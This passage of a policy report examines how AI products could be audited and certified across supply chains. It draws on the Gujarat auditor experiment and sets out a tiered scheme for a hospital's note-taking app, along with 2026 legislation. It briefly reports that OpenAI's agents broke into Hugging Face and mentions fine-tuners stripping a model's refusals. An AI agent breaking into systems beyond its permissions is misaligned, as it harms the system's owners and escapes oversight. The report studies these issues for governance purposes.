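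Buyers also have trouble detecting copied paperwork because they see so few reports. Each of Delve's clients showed its customers one report, which could look normal on its own. The repeated sentences became obvious only when a leak let people compare hundreds of reports.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that better incentives can fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and measured their air and water pollution.

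The scheme had strict rules. Auditors needed relevant degrees and fresh approval every two years. They could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify them for false reports. But everybody involved agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, which means many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

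The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories into a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks more closely earned more.

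Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked factories that still hired their own auditors, which let the researchers compare the two systems.

| Measure | Factory hired its own auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that re-checks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
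| All readings within the limit six months later | 57% | 60% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. In the old system, auditors reported only 7% of soot and dust readings as over the limit, while the re-checks found 59% over it. The auditors seem to have chosen readings that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked too good.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing worse auditors with better ones. How strict they were depended on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work.

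Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but this result is less certain because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping their extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose from 57% to 60%, which could be due to chance.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close factories or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a much stronger reason to clean up than they gave other factories.

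Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this change had an effect of its own. The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors and the people re-checking them might have started to collude if it had gone on longer.

### What would carry over to AI

The conflict of interest is the same in AI certification, so assigning auditors and checking their work would probably make them more honest there too. Re-checks would be easier in one respect, because a second auditor can test exactly the same product if the app firm keeps the certified version of its app. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest re-checker can get different readings.

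But the Gujarat auditors measured known pollutants with standard methods and compared them with legal limits. The equivalent for the hospital's app would be an agreed set of uncertain doses and a minimum score. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit would be harder to re-check, because two competent auditors could disagree about whether a risk assessment was adequate. Auditors also need time to understand a complex product, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than a year where this matters.

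The Gujarat audits were also compulsory, although about 30% of eligible factories failed to submit one each year. The reform did not change that share. If certification is voluntary, an app firm that dislikes its assigned auditor could leave the scheme and get a certificate from an easier one. Random assignment would therefore work best if the law required certification or large buyers accepted only one scheme.

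Honest audits would also cost more. The fixed fee in Gujarat was almost twice what factories had been paying. If an AI audit costs £10,000 and a second auditor repeats one in five at the same price, the re-checks add an average of £2,000 per firm. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated benefits in Gujarat of about $7,300 per factory, against extra costs of $1,300. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, and the app firm would struggle to afford even an extra £2,000.

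### Vetting the auditors

A scheme owner can also try to keep bad auditors out. In January 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had not effectively implemented its process for authorising the private organisations that carry out CMMC assessments, even though CMMC has an accreditation body and government assessors. By March 2026, there were about ten certificates for every authorised organisation, so one vetting mistake could cast doubt on the security of about ten contractors.

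Better vetting would help with incompetent auditors but less with lenient ones, since Gujarat's auditors had the right degrees and regular approvals and still reported false numbers. An accreditation body would learn more by repeating some of each auditor's tests than by rechecking staff qualifications.

### Which remedies work against which kinds of gaming

| Remedy | Most useful against | Does little about |
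|---|---|---|
| Random assignment and central payment | Lenient auditors | False evidence that deceives an honest auditor |
| Unannounced re-checks | Lenient auditors, preparation for the audit date | Narrow scope |
| Public register | Narrow scope, copied paperwork | Optimising for a known test |
| Withdrawal of certificates | Any gaming that somebody detects | Gaming that nobody detects |
| Auditor liability | Careless or lenient auditors | Auditors with no money to pay damages |
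| Penalties for false claims | False evidence | Claims that are true but misleading |

Assigning auditors at random removes their reason to please the client, but an honest auditor can still be fooled. DeepDelver believed that a more reputable audit firm had accepted some of Delve's invented material, including the board minutes, even though the firm wrote its own tests. Auditors therefore need to get some evidence directly from its source, for example by pulling the app's logs from the host instead of accepting a screenshot.

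Re-checks work best when the firm doesn't know the date. In Gujarat, factories knew in advance when the auditor would come and could run their filters that day, and the reform didn't change this. Surprise checks are cheap to run on software. A scheme could send the app firm's live product a few unmarked test dictations each week, with the hospital's agreement and without real patients' data. It should write new dictations regularly, because a firm that tuned its product to the published ones would also score better on a re-check that reused them.

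A public register would let the hospital see whether the certificate covers the app and which version the auditor tested. Few hospitals would check it, so the scheme owner should analyze the data too. If it collected every audit report, it could automatically compare their wording to find copied conclusions without waiting for a leak. It could also look for scores that bunch just above the pass mark, as the factory readings did just under the limit. But text comparison will become less useful because a language model can now write a different set of policies for every client at almost no cost.

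How well withdrawal deters cheating depends on how often false audits are caught. With the £8,000 gain from the earlier example, if a second auditor repeats 20% of audits and catches 70% of the false ones, a penalty of about £57,000 is enough to deter cheating. If it repeats only 2%, the penalty has to be about £570,000, which could bankrupt a small audit firm and might make a regulator reluctant to impose it. Frequent re-checks with moderate penalties are therefore a more believable deterrent than rare re-checks with very large ones. The register also has to show withdrawals promptly, or the app firm could keep using a certificate it has lost.

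Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful even when no scheme owner is watching. But damages come years later, and only if somebody can trace the harm to the audit. An audit firm with few assets can close instead of paying, so a scheme could require auditors to carry insurance. Insurers would have their own reason to find out how auditors work. Auditors would pass on the cost, and some might refuse to examine risky products, including the clinical apps that most need auditing.

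Penalties for false claims apply to the supplier itself. The defence contractor LOGZONE's settlement shows what a company risks by overstating its security to the American government. The law behind it also lets insiders sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. This is valuable because false evidence is hard to detect from outside. Much of the case against Delve, for example, came from former customers and, according to Captain Compliance, an employee. A hospital not covered by such a law could put a similar penalty in its contract. It would still have to read the certificate's scope carefully, because a supplier that truthfully certifies only its office network has made no false claim.

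## How could a tiered scheme for AI be designed, and what are the alternatives?

Under a tiered scheme for AI, the eight-person app firm in the hospital example could face tougher checks if its app suggests doses than if it tidies notes. The scheme's owner would have to decide what puts a firm in each tier, who requires the certificate, who pays for it, how buyers verify it, and what happens when a supplier's certificate lapses.

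### What decides a firm's level

Williams and colleagues suggest that a rule for identifying risky modifiers should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many firms. None of the obvious criteria fully meets all four requirements.

| Criterion | Does it track risk? | Is it easy to measure? | How a firm could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of firm | Poorly, since eight people can make a dangerous app | Yes | Move risky work to a small subsidiary |
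| Capability of the original model | Well for hacking or weapons, poorly for wrong doses | Roughly, by training compute | Start from a model just below the threshold |
| Kind of modification | Fairly well | Yes, if an auditor can compare versions | Describe retraining as a minor update |
| Risk of the use | Well | No, it takes judgement | Sell the product as a general-purpose tool |

Use is the best single guide for the hospital, but it misses a fine-tuner that strips out a model's refusals and releases the result for general use. A workable rule could combine use with the kind of modification:

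- Level 1 is for products whose mistakes are only a nuisance, and for firms that can't change what a product does. A certifier reviews a questionnaire.
- Level 2 is for products whose mistakes could hurt someone, but whose output a person checks first. An outside auditor also tests each version.
- Level 3 is for products that give advice or act where a mistake could do serious harm, and for firms that knowingly weaken a highly capable model's safeguards. It adds access to weights and training data, continuous monitoring and surprise re-checks.

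The test for weakened safeguards is adapted from Williams and colleagues. They would start with models that are already regulated and add duties for a firm that knowingly makes significant changes to the safeguards or has other reasons to think its changes create unacceptable risk. That firm would have to register and show that the risk is still acceptable. The word "knowingly" excludes accidental damage, so the Level 2 tests would have to catch it.

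Size would affect the fee and the paperwork but not the level.

Someone also has to assign the tiers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to frontier models, compares three options. Developers can rate themselves, which is fast but unverified. Regulators can set legal thresholds, which are authoritative but slow and coarse. The paper recommends the third option, in which an independent body certifies the rating. Such a body could not rate thousands of small firms from scratch, so each firm could propose its own rating and the body could check it against a public list of examples.

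Auditors also have to be able to deliver Level 3. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider the upper two of their four assurance levels infeasible for now, both technically and organisationally. A scheme that guaranteed detection of any deception by the client would be promising too much.

### Demand, payment and checking

The hospital is the natural party to demand the certificate because its suppliers want its business. Its contract with the integrator would include a flow-down clause extending the requirement to every firm that can change what the product does. A group of hospitals would do this better than a single hospital because it could set one minimum score for dose warnings.

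The app firm would pay a fixed fee into a central fund, which would assign and pay the auditor. California's new law on AI verifiers sets a weaker rule. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may take payment at market rates from the firm it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The verifier still depends on that firm for repeat business.

Auditors can also depend on a developer to cover the cost of an audit. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The investigators also used a model from the same family as the attacking agents. Few auditors could have paid for those credits themselves, though none of this shows that METR went easy on OpenAI. The app firm's auditor could more easily cover its own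 costs, because 200 test dictations cost very little to run.

Whenever the app starts, the hospital's software would check its certificate by looking up the product, permitted use, exact version and expiry date in the public register, because ward staff won't do this by hand.

### When an upstream certificate lapses

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when an important one fails. One of an app firm's assumptions would be that its fine-tuner's certificate is valid. If every lapse immediately invalidated the certificates that depend on it, a late renewal by one popular supplier could take thousands of working products off the register overnight. But an app could keep a certificate that rests on fraudulent tests if lapses never affected dependent certificates.

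The rule could depend on why the certificate ended:

| What happened upstream | What the app firm must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal is late | Keep the tested version and take on no new customers | 90 days |
| The supplier closed or retired the model | Find someone to handle fault reports, or replace the model | Next full assessment |
| Somebody found a serious fault | Switch off the affected function, or show by testing that the fault doesn't affect the app | One working day |
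| The supplier faked its evidence | Discard that evidence and retest, with a person checking every output meanwhile | 60 days |

The deadlines have to allow for how many auditors are available. If 2,000 products relied on a supplier that had faked its tests, and each took one auditor two days to retest, 100 auditors would need 40 working days.

A firm that tests more for itself depends less on its suppliers' certificates. When the fine-tuner renews its certificate late, an app firm that relied on the fine-tuner's results loses most of its evidence on dose warnings, but it loses little if its own auditor has tested the warnings on the whole app.

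### The scheme in the hospital

Certifiers have had no agreed breakdown of who is responsible for what. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), by an international group of experts, found no guidance on which firm an auditor should ask about a particular claim. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) partly fills this gap with a matrix of each party's responsibilities at each stage of a system's life.

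The table does something similar for the open-weight version of the hospital's app, which drafts ward notes for a doctor to approve.

| Organisation | Level | Evidence it owes | Duties and information it passes downstream | Duties and information it passes upstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None, because the scheme can't compel it | Whatever it publishes | Conditions of safe use, fault notices | None |
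| Fine-tuner | 2 | Dose tests on each version, signed record of origin | Test results and known limits | Faults in the original model |
| Cloud host | 1 | Its existing security certificate | A signed version number with each answer | None |
| App firm | 2 | Dose tests on the whole app, nightly test results | Permitted uses, notice of changes | The minimum dose score, reports of missed warnings |
| Integrator | 2 | Proof that the app can't write to the record unless a doctor approves | Instructions for doctors | The flow-down clause, reports of wrong doses |
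| Hospital | None, but a named manager signs a declaration | Approval times that suggest doctors read the drafts | Training for doctors | The certificate requirement, wrong doses within one working day |

If the hospital switched on dose suggestions, the fine-tuner, the app firm and the integrator would all move to Level 3. The hospital would have to notify them and should expect to pay more.

The developer is the scheme's weak point because it gains nothing from taking part. The fine-tuner and the app firm therefore have to run their own tests to make up for any evidence the developer doesn't provide.

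### Three failures

**An unannounced model update.** In the API version of the example, the developer points the model's name at a newer model one Tuesday. The app flagged 190 of its 200 test dictations on Monday night, but it flags only 176 on Tuesday night. The host's signed version number has also changed. The app firm returns to the dated version if the developer still offers it, and otherwise suspends the app. It sends the hospital a list of Tuesday's notes for doctors to check again. The scheme limits the damage to about a day. If the new model had got worse at something the nightly test doesn't cover, such as recording allergies, only the version number would have revealed the change.

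**An uncertified fine-tune from a public hub.** The app firm finds a free medical model on Hugging Face, published under a pseudonym, that does better on exam questions than the model the firm pays for. The hospital's software blocks it because its hash isn't in the register. The firm could still adopt the model if it took on the fine-tuner's duties and traced the model to a known original. Even then, the firm's auditor could not rule out hidden behaviour from unknown training data, which is a good reason to refuse such a model at Level 3.

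The scheme protects this hospital, but the model stays on the hub, and a clinic that never asks for certificates can still buy an app built on that model.

If the app firm moves its wrapper to a cheaper developer's API, it saves £2,000 a month. Changing the original model requires a full assessment, which costs, say, £10,000 and takes six weeks. A firm that declared the switch would still save money overall within the first year. But a firm that hid it would avoid the £10,000 cost and gain about £3,000 by switching six weeks sooner.

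The hospital sees only the app firm's server, so it can't easily tell which model wrote a note. The integrator could require the app to pass on the host's signature, which the app firm could not forge, with each answer. Some app firms send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a better model. They would have to certify every model they use and the rule for choosing between them.

### Firms that deal with many others

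A few organisations could check certificates for thousands of firms at once, and some already screen their customers or suppliers.

| Organisation | Whom it could reach | Checks already in use | Way round them |
|---|---|---|---|
| API provider | Its direct customers | Usage rules, monitoring, identity checks for some risky work | Another provider or an open-weight model |
| Cloud host | Firms that rent its servers or hosted models | Account terms, usually with few questions about purpose | Another host or the firm's own machines |
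| Model hub | People who upload or download models | Permission before download, for some models | An ungated copy |
| App store | Mainly makers of consumer apps | Review before listing | A web version |
| Large buyer | Its suppliers | Microsoft's demand for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or another outside assessment | Selling to someone else |

API providers have the most control over fine-tuning. When a customer fine-tunes a model, they supply both the model and the computing infrastructure, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). A provider could therefore refuse to run the modified model until it passed a safety test. Williams and colleagues note that many developers say they already monitor what customers do, and that some limit the rate of fine-tuning.

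App stores would help less, because a reviewer who approves the app today can't know what its hosted model will answer next month.

Reviewing each customer individually would be expensive. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. At half a day each, 18,000 reviews would occupy about 41 people for a year. Searching a register automatically would cost almost nothing, but the register would have to exist first.

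There are good reasons not to give these companies more power. Williams and colleagues warn that making developers responsible for their customers could entrench the developers' position. A provider that sold its own note-taking app could also delay a rival's approval. Cen and colleagues found that relationships in the AI industry are already concentrated among a few companies, which increases the risk.

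The privacy objection to monitoring is that a provider might have to store conversations for long periods to police how customers use a model. In the hospital's case, these would include patients' dictations. Williams and colleagues also point out that refusing customers for past breaches would require some sort of central register. A mistake in that register could shut a small firm out of the whole market.

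Both objections are weaker if the host only checks whether a certificate is valid. The host would have to accept certificates from any approved auditor, explain refusals and allow appeals. It would need to record the certificate number and the model version, but not the dictations.

Public buyers raise fewer of these concerns, since a hospital group doesn't usually compete with its suppliers. Williams and colleagues suggest the US government's 2024 guidance on buying AI (since replaced) as a model for voluntary guidance to developers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into procurement, with the strictest for areas such as health and defence. Practice may be moving that way. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step*, the British trade body techUK reports that procurement teams are starting to make AI governance a contractual obligation, but it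 gives no figures.

### Alternatives to certification

| Approach | Firms it reaches | Cost | Ways to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered certification | Those whose customers, hosts or regulators insist | Thousands of pounds a year for most firms above Level 1 | Narrow scope, a lenient auditor, customers who don't ask |
| Safeguards built in upstream | All API customers, and open-weight users until they retrain the model | Mostly the developer's | Retraining an open-weight model |
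| Legal liability | Any firm a victim can identify and sue | Low until something goes wrong | Few assets, hidden causes |
| Insurance | Policyholders | A premium, and sometimes an inspection | Going without cover |
| Direct regulation of uses | Firms that sell for a regulated use | High for those firms | Selling a general-purpose tool |
| Registration without audit | Firms that register | Very low | Not registering, or giving false details |

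Safeguards built in upstream protect a small firm without any work on its part. Developers can also leave a safety margin, or "buffer", for the modifications they expect. But many upstream measures are impractical for open-weight models, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, and no developer is likely to have tested the app firm's request for tidy notes.

Liability reaches further than certification because it applies whether or not a customer asks for it. But an injured patient would have to show which firm was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm, and the firms hold most of the evidence. Contracts between the firms can also shift the damages to the one least able to pay. Lawmakers could help by requiring courts to presume that a firm was responsible unless it shows otherwise, which would give the app firm a strong reason to keep its test records.

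Some lawyers have proposed strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove carelessness. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that this would discourage firms from using AI agents unless they had practical ways to manage and insure the risk. A certificate could be one of those ways. Under California's SB 813, an audit under a recognised standard will count as relevant but not conclusive evidence when somebody sues over harm from an AI system. The rule covers firms that develop, modify or use AI, so the app firm and even the hospital could benefit.

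Insurers are beginning to consider outside assurance when they decide on cover, according to techUK. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. Until governments do, the app firm may not know whether its policy covers a wrong dose.

Direct regulation best suits products that suggest doses. The regulator can require the finished app to meet a minimum standard, whichever firm in the chain weakened it. But as the EU's AI Act already shows, direct regulation misses dangerous models that have no listed purpose, and it is expensive for small firms.

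Registration would do the least to improve any one product, but it would supply the missing list of downstream firms. Williams and colleagues note that registration could help regulators decide whether stricter rules are necessary. Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious register for AI agents, in which each entry would tie an agent to a legally responsible person and organisations would deal only with registered agents. They say the idea still needs to be tested in practice.

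Registration could also make certification cheaper. Suppose 20,000 firms modify or wrap models, and 1,000 of them sell products that could injure someone. At £10,000 each, auditing every firm would cost £200 million a year. Registering all of them for £50 each and auditing only the 1,000 would cost £11 million. Some firms would lie about their products to avoid an audit, so the regulator would need to inspect a sample of the unaudited firms.

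Reed and colleagues argue that putting the whole burden on one party makes it responsible for things it can't know or control. The same reasoning supports combining upstream safeguards for API customers, registration for everybody, certification for risky products, and liability for whatever the other three miss.

### Proposals in late 2026

Three American states passed laws on outside verification in 2026. The laws range from requiring yearly audits of large developers to ordering a study.

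| Measure | Status | Whom auditors would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, with audits from January 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026, with criteria due by January 2028 | Firms that volunteer |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Nobody, since it creates a register of auditors |
| California companion-chatbot bills | Each through one chamber by early August 2026 | Chatbot operators |
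| Virginia SB 384 | Signed in April 2026 | Nobody, since it orders a study |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress, released by mid-June 2026 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor will check whether a developer has followed the safety framework it wrote itself, so the law shares SOC 2's main weakness. The developer can redact the report before sending it to the state, and no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. DLA Piper considers it too early to say whether the public reports will affect vendors that build on the models, though the app firm could at least read its developer's report.

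California's SB 813 is more relevant to small firms because verifiers can assess any AI system or model. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading, since SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to have an audit. CIO Dive quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, who sees the laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement.

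The chatbot bills come closest to requiring audits further down the supply chain. According to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), operators would need independent child-safety audits, and the auditors would report to California's attorney general. An operator could be a small company selling a wrapper around another company's model.

Under the draft federal Great American AI Act, a government centre for AI standards would license verifiers, and large frontier developers would have to hire them (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports a revenue threshold of $500 million, which would exclude almost every fine-tuner and wrapper developer. The draft would also restrict the states for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

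The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) favours professional certification for individual assessors as a first step. It says the market is too immature for accrediting assurance firms or certifying their methods, and it does not cover the certification of AI products. It also provides £11 million for new assurance techniques. A consortium led by BCS, the professional body for IT, began work in June 2026 on a code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information assessors need. The consortium's initial term is one year.

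None of this will get the hospital a certificate for its app soon. It is also unclear how many assessors there will be. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* reports that the government expects the British market for their services to grow about eighteenfold by 2035, while techUK's representative expects sixfold growth over a decade.

### Would private verifiers set weak standards?

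Supporters of private verifiers argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to check AI themselves. A member of Fathom, the group that promotes the American model, argues in Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the public now depends almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal. The idea has support from both parties. Virginia's bill passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026), though it only ordered a study. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the verifiers to accounting firms, but the allegations about SOC 2 reports make that comparison less reassuring.

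Critics fear that verifiers will compete for clients by being lenient. California's law leaves room for this because verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply, and the state sets criteria for verifiers but no pass mark for products. The state can suspend a verifier for poor work or conflicts of interest, but it may struggle to prove that a test was too easy if no official test exists.

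The tests may also be poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment but warns that tests that measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build. The British roadmap cites an estimate that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group pointed out that standards bodies know how to write procedures but have no mandate to decide how much risk society should accept. Without direction from government, they may impose their own values or leave the choice to each firm, and buyers then can't compare certificates. The group wanted governments to set the objectives and help create demand.

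Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. This would address much of the criticism, but it would require legislation and enough experts who could earn more at the companies they supervise. A hospital group could act sooner by writing its own dose test and requiring every supplier to pass it. Verifiers could then still compete on price, but not by offering an easier test.
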